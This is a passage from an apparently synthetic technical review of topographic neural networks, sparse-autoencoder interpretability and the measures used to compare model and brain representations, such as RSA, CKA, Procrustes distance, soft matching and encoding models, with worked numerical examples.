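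The effect did not carry over to a smaller transformer with four blocks. The ratio was 1.19 without the loss, 1.42 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.12 at full strength. This is weak counterevidence, because each setting had only one small network, and the weights of the full-strength network grew to more than three times their usual size. A later run at $\alpha = 0.38$, calculated to apply about the same pressure as full strength did in the larger network, gave a ratio of 1.11.

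### The count of active features

The number of active features in the autoencoder fell by 11% at full strength. Ranka and colleagues treat the fall as suggestive evidence of less superposition, because a network whose activity needs fewer features to describe might be less entangled. However, the count is inconsistent with the autoencoder they describe.

That autoencoder has 2,048 features and uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. An older method, the L1 penalty, penalizes features in proportion to their total activity and lets the number of active features vary. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that TopK controls this number more precisely. Ranka and colleagues set $k$ to 32, so no token should have more than 32 active features, but they report over 1,100 per token.

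The likely explanation is in an appendix, which describes another autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 1,536 features, four for each unit. Its counts are 1,304, 1,316 and 1,189, which are close to the main figures and follow the same pattern. The small transformer's reported count of 445 also fits, since four features for each of its 128 units would make 512. If the main figures came from autoencoders like these, more than 80% of the features were active at once in an ordinary network.

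*Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for studying the internals of vision models, reports that autoencoders for vision can work well with much less sparsity than those for language. But this autoencoder does not seem to have worked well. Its features scored between 0.021 and 0.026 for selectivity, as if each responded equally to about 90 of the 100 classes. An autoencoder's features should be more selective than the raw units, but these were less selective, so a modest fall in their number is poor evidence about superposition.

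Ranka and colleagues also report that "dead" features, those active on fewer than one token in a thousand, rose from 0.2% to 3.8% of the dictionary. They count this as a sign of more specialised representations, but a dead feature may be an entry the autoencoder failed to use. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates how much of a dictionary is in use from whether the active entries correspond to features of the model, which needs its own test.

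The full-strength networks were also 1.6 percentage points less accurate, which complicates the comparison. Across all nine networks, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. Once Ranka and colleagues allowed for accuracy, two of the three full-strength networks had fewer active features than expected and one had more. On average they had 23 fewer than expected, compared with a total fall of 140. This calculation can't properly separate the effect of the loss from that of accuracy, because the networks with the strongest loss were also the least accurate. The researchers say comparing equally accurate networks would settle the matter.

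### Clear maps of small differences

The selectivity score and the autoencoder reduce a network to a few numbers. Binhuraib and colleagues looked directly at the maps in Topoformer, their transformer for language.

In ordinary self-attention, the match between a query $q$ and a key $k$ is $\sum_i q_i k_i$, so each number in the query meets only its counterpart in the key. Topoformer arranges the numbers on a grid and lets each key number meet a whole neighbourhood of query numbers:

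$$\text{match} = \sum_i k_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} q_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is a circular patch of the grid around position $i$. Nearby query numbers contribute to mostly the same sums, which encourages them to become alike. A second change replaces the full set of connections after attention with local ones, which extends the map to the values and the outputs. The model needs no topographic loss, because the wiring prevents the numbers from swapping places freely, as the channels of an ordinary network can.

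Binhuraib and colleagues used this design in a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. It scored 75.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 76.9 for the same model without the map. They then gave it eight sets of 76 sentences. Units that responded more strongly to sentences about living things formed clear zones, as did units that responded more strongly to concrete meanings than to abstract ones. Maps for grammatical features were less distinct.

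The zones looked clearer on the map than in the underlying activity. Each unit's colour showed the statistical significance of its preference, and a tiny preference can be highly significant. For example, a unit might average 10.0 for sentences about living things and 10.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 38 sentences of each kind. The difference has a $t$ value of 4.4, well beyond the usual thresholds, so the unit would get a strong colour despite responding almost equally to both kinds.

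Topoformer's overall pattern of activity across units was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, with small deviations, just as in a model without a map. Binhuraib and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units remain a problem and that the map's dimensions were not easy to interpret. They say the same of the human language network. They do think the two-dimensional picture makes the preferences easier to see, which seems fair. They suggest extracting monosemantic features as a next step.

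### Removing and driving a patch

A map might be more useful for intervening in a network than for reading it. The strongest example is Topo-Omni, the model with a single sheet for vision, hearing and language. AlKhamissi and colleagues first worked out how its activity for each category differs from its activity for the rest:

$$v_c = \text{mean activity for } c - \text{mean activity for all other categories}$$

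They then added a multiple of $v_c$ to selected units to drive them towards the category, or subtracted it to suppress them. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision area, the model could identify almost no faces, while its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects was largely unchanged. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected face identification. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. The same treatment had much weaker effects for the other categories.

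This is better evidence of a functional component than the patching ratios are, because the model's answers changed and the effect was specific. But it doesn't show that the map was necessary. The version without the spatial loss had about as many selective units, and they were equally selective but scattered across its sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can find and remove such units in models without a map.

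Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this in an AlexNet that had learned to tell photographs apart without labels. They compared each unit's responses to faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, as neuroscientists do to find patches in the brain. Then they set the outputs of all the units selective for one category to zero and tested the network on 1,000 kinds of object, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses.

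When Prince and colleagues removed the face-selective units, accuracy fell by 53 percentage points for the ten kinds of object affected most. Removing the scene-selective units barely changed accuracy for those ten, raising it by 2 points. When they removed equal numbers of random units, no kind of object lost much more accuracy than the others. So a network with no map showed the separate deficits that people might expect from one with patches.

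Other ordinary networks contain similar groups. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports face- and scene-selective units in self-supervised ResNet-50 networks. In ordinary language models, researchers have found units whose removal impairs performance on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Its own experiments compare removing such units with removing random units or the least active ones. Studies of topographic models need similar controls.

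Clustering matters in brain experiments because an electrode or a magnetic pulse affects everything in one place. In an artificial network, a researcher with a list of units can switch off 300 scattered ones as easily as 300 neighbours. A map is therefore most useful for simulating experiments on brains, which is one of the uses AlKhamissi and colleagues propose. It is less useful for finding parts of an artificial network, where a list of units is an alternative.

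### Where a function sits and what a unit means

Even a successful removal leaves the meaning of the units uncertain. In Prince and colleagues' network, removing the "face" units most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds, and also of seat belts and cradles, which often appear in photographs with people. Removing the "word" units impaired the recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. The more strongly a kind of object activated the units, the more its recognition tended to suffer when they were removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy. The units' activity was therefore a better guide to their role than their category names were.

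The training photographs have no classes called "face" or "word", so some of these surprises come from the test. But Topo-Omni has a similar problem. Its body cluster responds to faces about as strongly as to bodies, and its responses across ten conditions don't significantly match those of the human body area. A person who read "bodies" off the map would have found a real cluster but misunderstood what it responds to.

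Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with cortex. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that calling a region selective means, at a minimum, that it responds preferentially to some stimulus, which does not establish that it represents a category. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, explain the layout of IT with general principles instead of built-in mechanisms for each category. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that they suggest treating IT as a single system with specialised parts rather than a set of separate modules.

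The best remaining argument for maps is that a picture of the whole sheet might reveal a cluster that nobody thought to test for, whereas a test for face units finds only face units. But a map fitted after training could do this too, without reducing accuracy. Ranka and colleagues list a comparison with such a map as future work. If the fitted map is just as useful, topographic training would help the reader only if it changed the features themselves in a helpful way. So far, the evidence for that is the disputed fall in active features and the patching ratios.

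It may be better to arrange features than units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyse about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers, without arranging them on a map. They found a progression from simple patterns to meaningful content, as well as specialised features for curves and for positions in the image. Arranging these thousands of features could make them easier to go through.

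*Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) orders the entries of a dictionary learned from small patches of photographs. It places the entries on a square grid and divides the grid into overlapping neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 entries. It penalises using entries from the same neighbourhood less than using entries that are far apart. In a simplified version, the penalty for each neighbourhood is the square root of the sum of its squared activities. Two entries with activity 1 then have a total penalty of √2, or about 1.41, if they share a neighbourhood, and 2 if they don't. The learned entries are small edge detectors that change smoothly across the grid.

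The same penalty could be added to a sparse autoencoder to map features instead of units. But it would place features that tend to be active at the same time near each other, even if their meanings differ, so the features for cows and grass might end up as neighbours.

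## How is similarity between a model and a brain measured?

Most claims that a model is brain-like are about its responses rather than its layout. Researchers test them by showing the same images to the model and to people or animals, and recording the activity of both. The results form two tables with one row per image: $X$, with a column for each unit in the model, and $Y$, with a column for each neuron or voxel. A brain similarity score is a single number that measures how well the tables match. The tables rarely have the same number of columns, and nobody knows in advance which column of $X$ corresponds to which column of $Y$, so each measure needs its own rule for what counts as a match.

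### Predicting brain responses

An encoding model predicts each voxel's responses with a weighted sum of the model's units. Researchers usually find the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y$ holds one voxel's responses to all the images and $w$ holds one weight per unit. The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. Without the second term, a layer of 2,048 units could fit a voxel's responses to 700 images perfectly even if the responses were random, because there are more weights than images. For the same reason, researchers score the predictions on images they did not use to fit the weights.

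*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) followed this procedure with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large set of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Four people had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. Khosla and Williams fitted the weights on 70% of the photographs, chose $\lambda$ with another 10%, and correlated the predicted and actual responses for the remaining 20%. They then averaged the correlations over all voxels in a region.

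Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel responds somewhat differently each time a person sees the same photograph. Researchers use repeated viewings to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given this variation, and divide the raw score by it. If the raw correlation is 0.42 and the ceiling is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.70.

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report how well one brain matches another on the same measure, as a second reference point. This figure is usually below the noise ceiling because brains differ. On common tests with macaque IT and human fMRI, models already reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain figure. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new tests more than small gains on the old ones.

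Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues started in 2018, averages several scores. The original version used three: how well a model predicts neurons in macaque V4, how well it predicts neurons in macaque IT, and how closely its pattern of recognition errors matches people's. Later versions added V1, V2 and many more data sets. The average therefore mixes similarity in neural responses with similarity in behaviour. A model with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 gets the same average as one with 0.5 on all three, although the first predicts neurons better and the second makes errors more like a person's.

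### Comparing distances between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't pair units with voxels at all. It compares which images each system treats as alike. Researchers compute the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of images, $D_{ab} = \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert$, once for the model and once for the brain. Then they correlate the two lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{a<b}\left(D^X_{ab}, D^Y_{ab}\right)$$

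A thousand images give 499,500 distances in each list.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, works in a similar way but starts from similarities. After subtracting each column's average, the table $XX^T$ gives the similarity of every pair of images in the model, and $YY^T$ does the same for the brain. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and the usual version is

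$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^T Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

Procrustes distance treats the images as a cloud of points. It turns one cloud, and flips it if necessary, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures the remaining gap:

$$d = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

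$Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, but unlike regression, it can't stretch some directions and shrink others to improve the fit. Researchers first give both clouds the same centre and overall size, and if one has fewer columns, they can add columns of zeros.

### Rotating two units by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer with two units receives three photographs. One unit, $f$, responds only to faces, and the other, $w$, responds only to wheels. A second layer has the same activity rotated by 45 degrees, so its units are $u = (f + w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (w - f)/\sqrt{2}$.

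| Photograph | Face unit $f$ | Wheel unit $w$ | Rotated unit $u$ | Rotated unit $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | −2.12 |
| Parked car | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 4 | 4.95 | 0.71 |

The distances between the photographs are the same in both layers:

| | Portrait | Parked car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Parked car | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 3 | 0 |

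The rotated units' responses to the portrait and the car, for example, differ by 0.71 and 4.95. The squares of these differences, 0.5 and 24.5, add up to 25, so the distance is still 5. RSA and CKA between the layers are exactly 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Regression also gives a perfect score, since $f = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$.

But the units have changed. Unit $u$ responds to both faces and wheels, and unit $v$'s activation rises for wheels and falls for faces. Someone who looked at the images that activate $u$ most would call it polysemantic. If the first layer matched a brain perfectly on any of these measures, the second would too, so a high score is no evidence that a person could interpret single units.

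A low score isn't evidence against it either. Suppose a third layer has four copies of the face unit and one wheel unit. The distances become 7.21, 4 and 6, RSA with the first layer drops to 0.37, and CKA drops to 0.88, even though every unit still responds to one thing. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives such copies as one reason why RSA and CKA can differ between networks whose units have the same tuning. Regression is less affected by the copies because it can divide a weight among them.

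Rotation leaves RSA scores exactly unchanged when the distances between activity patterns are ordinary straight-line distances. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between two patterns, which subtracts each pattern's average over the units. Rotation can change that average, so scores based on correlation can shift somewhat.

Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the first layer of AlexNet, which has 64 filters, many of them recognisable edge detectors. Hardly any edge detectors remained after the rotation, but CKA and Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

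### Matching single units

To detect a rotation, a measure has to compare units one at a time. One-to-one matching uses the Procrustes formula but allows $Q$ only to reorder the units. That requires equally many units on both sides, which almost never happens with a brain. Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced, removes the restriction by letting a unit divide itself among several partners:

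$$s = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the share of the matching given to the pair of model unit $i$ and brain unit $j$. The shares can't be negative, and every unit on the same side gets the same total. If both sides have the same number of units, $s$ is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

In the rotation example, the best pairing matches the face unit with $u$ (correlation 0.28) and the wheel unit with $v$ (0.90), for a score of 0.59. Soft matching therefore detects the rotation, which the other measures did not. However, the layer with four face units scores even lower, at 0.55, because some of the surplus face units have to be paired with the wheel unit. A low score can mean that features have become mixed within units or only that the two sides have different numbers of each kind of unit.

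Noise causes a similar problem, since soft matching pairs every unit, however unreliable. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, let some units go unmatched. In one simulation, they compared two candidates with a reference set of 100 units. The better candidate contained all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise, and the worse one contained only 80 of the 100 plus 20 other units. Ordinary soft matching rated the worse candidate as more similar to the reference (0.415 versus 0.339), while partial matching rated the better one as more similar (0.715 versus 0.645). With human fMRI, the voxels that partial matching left out tended to be the unreliable ones. In pairs of ResNet-18 networks, well-matched units responded most strongly to similar images, while unmatched units did not.

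Superposition also lowers matching scores. If two networks have the same features but mix them into their units differently, the units won't match well. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that a unit mixing $n$ independent features equally has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a unit that carries one of them, or 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, and the two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently. When they compared sparse autoencoder features instead of units, soft-matching scores rose sharply for the two larger sizes but fell for the smallest, perhaps because the paired networks of that size had few features in common. In pairs of ResNet-50 networks, the scores rose in a deep layer but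 fell in an intermediate one.

Longon and colleagues also used the autoencoder features to predict activity in the human ventral stream. In the participant whose results they present in detail, predictions improved by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. This may mean that the features are closer than the units to what the brain represents, but the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoder may have constructed new features instead of recovering the network's own.

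*A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems* (Prince, 2024) suggests a regression that uses few units and only positive weights, as a compromise between regression and matching. In a case study of face and scene selectivity, ordinary encoding models did not distinguish aligned tuning from misaligned tuning. The rotation example shows how positive weights could help, because rebuilding the face unit from $u$ and $v$ requires subtracting $v$, which positive weights don't allow.

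### Do brains and models share preferred axes?

Comparing single units makes sense only if a system's particular units are special. Each unit is one axis of the space of possible activity, and if any rotated set of axes would work equally well, we would have no reason to expect two brains to share the same axes.

Khosla and Williams tested this by taking two trained networks and gradually rotating the activity of one of them. Its soft-matching score with the other network fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas the score should not have changed if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and for networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images. The axes therefore agree more than chance would predict, though far from perfectly. A later conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*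 (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), reports agreement between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

The likely cause is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. A common one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. In the face and wheel layer, no value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. In the rotated layer, it changes the portrait's value on $v$ from −2.12 to 0. The distances between the photographs change from 5, 4 and 3 to 2.92, 2.92 and 3, so the two layers are no longer equivalent, as they were before ReLU.

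Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match up to a linear transformation both before and after a nonlinear step, then each unit the task uses in one network has a counterpart in the other that is identical except for scaling. They also prove that in networks without redundant units, a match at the last layer generally implies that the earlier layers match too. If brains met these conditions, a good regression score would also imply matching units. They say researchers still have to check whether brains do.

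In vision transformers, the theorem covers the units inside each attention and processing step but not the residual stream, the running total to which each step adds its output, so individual numbers in that stream may have no counterparts in another network. The transformer units that Ranka and colleagues arranged on a grid add their output to this stream, which may be one reason they were so unselective both with and without the topographic loss.

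Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether preferred axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small networks to classify photographs while rewarding either high or low soft matching with a reference network. The networks with high matching were more accurate whichever layer the reward applied to, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, a network can lower its soft-matching score either by rotating the same information onto different axes or by representing different information, so the low-matching networks may have been less accurate because of a change in information rather than a change in axes.

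Shared axes also needn't be interpretable. Longon and colleagues note that two networks could learn the same mixtures of features, so that polysemantic units in one would match polysemantic units in the other. A match with fMRI data is even weaker evidence about single units, because each voxel combines the activity of many thousands of neurons.

### Measuring layout

All the measures described so far give the same result when a model's units swap places. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, reordering the units is a special case of the transformations, such as rotations, that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ignore. In regression each weight moves with its unit, and in matching each unit keeps its partner. The swaps that Margalit and colleagues used to arrange the TDANN's units could not have changed any of these scores. Testing whether a model has a cortex-like layout therefore requires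 measuring the layout itself.

The usual method is to plot the correlation between two units' responses against the distance between them on the sheet. For example, suppose a row has four units, two that respond to faces and two that respond to wheels. Units of the same kind correlate at 1 and units of different kinds at 0. If the order is face, face, wheel, wheel, the average correlation is 0.67 between neighbours and 0 at greater distances. If the order is face, wheel, face, wheel, it is 0 between neighbours, 1 at two steps and 0 at three. The TDANN's topographic loss rewards a correlation between similarity and closeness, which is 0.68 for the first row and −0.49 for the second. The RSA score between the two rows is 1.

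Smoothness summarises such a curve, or the corresponding curve for a property such as preferred edge angle, in one number. That number can mislead without the curve. Deb and colleagues measured smoothness in TopoNets as the gap between the highest and lowest correlation, which is 0.67 for the ordered row and 1 for the alternating one. A trained sheet is unlikely to alternate so regularly, but the example shows why the shape of the curve matters.

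To measure patches, researchers choose a threshold for selectivity, group neighbouring units that exceed it, and record the number and size of the resulting patches. The ordered row has one face patch of two units, and the alternating row has two patches of one unit each. The results depend on the threshold, so comparing a model with cortex requires applying the same rule to both.

| Measure | Stays the same when | Changes when | Result for the rotated layer |
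|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model (ridge regression) | units swap places or rotate | weighted sums of units predict the brain better or worse | 1 |
| RSA (straight-line distances) | units swap places or rotate | relative distances between images change, for instance through copied units | 1 |
| CKA | units swap places or rotate | similarities between images change, for instance through copied units | 1 |
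| Procrustes distance | units swap places or rotate | the cloud of images changes shape | 0 (no gap) |
| One-to-one and soft matching | units swap places | single units respond differently, or a kind of unit becomes more common | 0.59 |
| Smoothness, correlation against distance, patch size | the whole sheet turns or flips | units swap places | needs positions |

A topographic loss can still affect the response scores indirectly, by changing the features. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) compared TDANNs trained with different strengths of topographic loss. Predicting human voxels from the model hardly distinguished them from networks without the loss, as Margalit and colleagues had also found. Predicting the model's units from the voxels separated the networks clearly, and the most brain-like were TDANNs with $\alpha$ at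 0.25 or 0.5.

The reverse direction reveals features that the model has and the brain lacks, which an ordinary encoding model can give a weight of zero. But it also favours simple models. The TDANN could be easier to predict from almost any rich set of signals because its effective dimensionality is lower. The reverse direction also penalises a model for features that the brain has but fMRI is too coarse to detect.

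### Which measures recover known groups?

One way to choose between the measures is to test them on cases where the answer is known. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a study they first released in 2025, compared 35 vision models trained on the same photographs. The models belonged to six families, which differed in architecture or in whether training used labels. A good measure should give higher similarity within a family than between families. Wu and colleagues scored this with

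$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity and $\sigma^2$ is its variance.

| Measure | $d'$ for model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |

Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums in each system that correlate best with each other, scored only 1.55 and 1.02. Among the measures that fit one system to another, separation fell as the fit became more flexible.

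Wu and colleagues then applied the measures to ten visual regions in four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, to test whether, for example, V1 in one person resembles V1 in another more than it resembles other regions. The pattern was similar, with RSA, CKA and soft matching scoring higher than regression. Fusing all the measures into one similarity network raised $d'$ much further, to 12.42 for the model families and 21.45 for the brain regions. Some of that gain probably comes from the fusion procedure, which strengthens links between close neighbours and weakens the rest. Applying the same sharpening to RSA alone would show how much the other measures contribute.

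Thobani and colleagues used seven regions from the same data set and got the opposite result for regression and soft matching. Ridge regression separated the regions best and soft matching worst. Regression scores also followed the order from V1 to the higher areas more closely.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured separation. Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score, $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the average dissimilarity within a group and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to other groups. Suppose soft matching gives similarities of about 0.2 within regions and 0.1 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while regression gives 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Soft matching then has the higher $d'$ (5 versus 2), but regression has the higher silhouette score (0.33 versus 0.11). This can't be the full explanation, because soft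 matching also had a higher silhouette score than regression among Wu and colleagues' models.

The type of regression probably matters more for the brain data. Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights. A brain region can have more voxels than there are images to fit, and regression without a penalty then tends to predict new images badly. Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression, which is designed for this situation. Regression's low ranking for brain regions may therefore not apply to the encoding models most researchers use.

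Separating known groups is also only a partial test of a measure, because if a convolutional network and a transformer had learned the same representation, a measure that kept them far apart would be responding to something irrelevant. Khosla and Williams found that regression scored four such networks about equally as models of the brain, whereas soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores for the ventral stream. Thobani and colleagues separated the same four networks even more strongly by running ridge regression in both directions. How much two models appear to differ in their similarity to the brain therefore depends on both the measure and the direction of comparison.

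## What does a high brain similarity score leave open?

A model with a high brain similarity score may process images much as the brain does, or it may share only a few general features with the brain that are enough to score well on the images and measure the researchers chose. The score often doesn't show which is true, because very different models get similar scores and a match in responses puts only loose limits on how a model works inside.

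### Different models, similar scores

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested how well nine network architectures predict fMRI responses to 62 pictures of objects in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. All nine did well once the researchers had trained them and fitted a weighted mixture of their features to the brain data.

A much larger comparison gave a similar result. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested 224 models with over 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well. So did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with text. The choice of training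 images made the largest and most consistent difference. Conwell and colleagues suspect that standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible, since many models scored highly despite clear differences in their representations.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found equally small gaps between networks' scores on Brain-Score's macaque recordings. Across 15 networks, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The exception was V1, where three networks with a first stage designed to copy known properties of V1 scored significantly higher than the others. A score can therefore sometimes reveal a deliberate resemblance.

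*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers an explanation for the ties. The study analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of activity, from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. Each network could be reduced to the dimensions it shared most widely with other networks, fewer than 10 in all, with little effect on its similarity to human fMRI data. Networks may therefore tie because the scores mostly reflect what all of them learn from photographs. If so, whatever makes one network easier to interpret than another could lie almost entirely in the dimensions that hardly affect the score.

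### Equal accuracy on different parts of the response

Two encoding models can reach the same average score over voxels in different ways. Suppose two voxels in a region respond to the edges in an image and two respond to its colours. A model that predicts the edge voxels with a correlation of 0.8 and the colour voxels at 0 averages 0.4, the same as a model that predicts all four at 0.4.

In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in V1 to V4 of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times. They split each person's repeated responses in half and predicted one half from the other to find the response patterns across voxels that the person's brain produced reliably. The first three patterns carried 88.6% of the total weight on average.

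They then asked which of these patterns appeared in a model's predictions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the predicted responses, and $u$ is one of the reliable patterns, also with length 1, the coverage of that pattern is

$$\lVert Q^T u \rVert^2.$$

Coverage is 1 if the predictions can contain the whole pattern and 0 if they contain none of it. In the example above, the first model covers only the edge pattern, while the second covers both patterns.

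Nakamura and colleagues computed this for four architectures, each in a trained version and an untrained version with random weights, which can't recognise anything. In 29 cases the two versions predicted the brain with almost the same accuracy, within 0.01, but the trained version's coverage of the brain's reliable responses was higher by 0.149 on average. To judge the size of these gaps, the researchers predicted each brain from other people's brains. When two of those brains were equally accurate predictors, their coverage differed by less than 0.035 in 90% of cases. The gap between the trained and untrained networks exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 cases, and in 21 of those the trained network covered more.

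Such ties seem to be uncommon. Only 29 of the 448 possible comparisons across eight people, seven areas in each hemisphere and four architectures were this close. Coverage is also limited, because a model's predictions can contain the right pattern but assign it to the wrong images. Nakamura and colleagues therefore report coverage alongside accuracy.

### Matching one region but not its relations to others

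Each region of visual cortex resembles some regions more than others. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in another person's V1 best, V2 next best, and the face areas poorly. A model of V1 should show the same decline. The invented scores below show how two models can match V1 equally well but differ in whether they show this pattern.

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
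| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both models score 0.50 for V1, but the correlation with the human row is 1 for Model A's row and −0.70 for Model B's.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 47 image and video models. The fMRI data covered 19 visual regions in ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. On the ordinary scores, several models tied with the best one in most regions. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn from video without labels, scored highest overall.

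The patterns across regions were very consistent from person to person, and no model matched people's patterns as closely as people matched each other's. V-JEPA 2 had the best scores for single regions but did particularly badly on this test, since its patterns resembled the human ones only weakly in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to tie for the best on both tests, few models remained for most regions.

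Some of the original ties may come from the small sample. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied if its average fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's average, and that interval is wide with only ten people. Since every model was compared with the same ten people, comparing models person by person might separate more of them. This would not improve V-JEPA 2's result, because its problem is the shape of its pattern.

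*Limits to visual representational correspondence* describes another mismatch across stages. From lower to higher areas of the human brain, object representations become less sensitive to changes in an object's appearance. In 14 convolutional networks, they became more sensitive from lower to higher layers. A score that compares one brain region with its best-matching layer could miss this reversal completely.

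### The same scores from differently organised units

A hand-made rotation can turn single-purpose units into mixed ones without affecting RSA or CKA. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed that training can also reorganise units without changing these scores. They trained 20 small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an extra loss that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Units in the ordinary networks responded in varying degrees to several digits, while the extra loss made units specialise.

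| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (as variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The measure in the last row compares the shapes of two clouds of points, where each point is a unit and its coordinates are the unit's responses to the images. The extra loss split a continuous cloud into separate groups. It also made the networks rely on more separate sets of units for different digits, and lowered accuracy on heavily blurred digits from 31.8% to 28.2%.

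This result matters for interpretability because the three usual scores barely moved, even though a person labelling units one by one would find the specialists easier to name. But handwritten digits are a simple case, with ten classes that any successful network must separate. Bertram and colleagues report that the three scores stayed above 0.93 up to this strength of the extra loss. They also tried strengths up to five times greater, so a more drastic reorganisation may well lower the scores.

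The same researchers found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons in recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex was enough to bring the scores close to their maximum. RSA and CKA stayed near the maximum even for random subsets. A high score may therefore depend on a small part of a population, and the rest could be organised quite differently.

### One function, many representations

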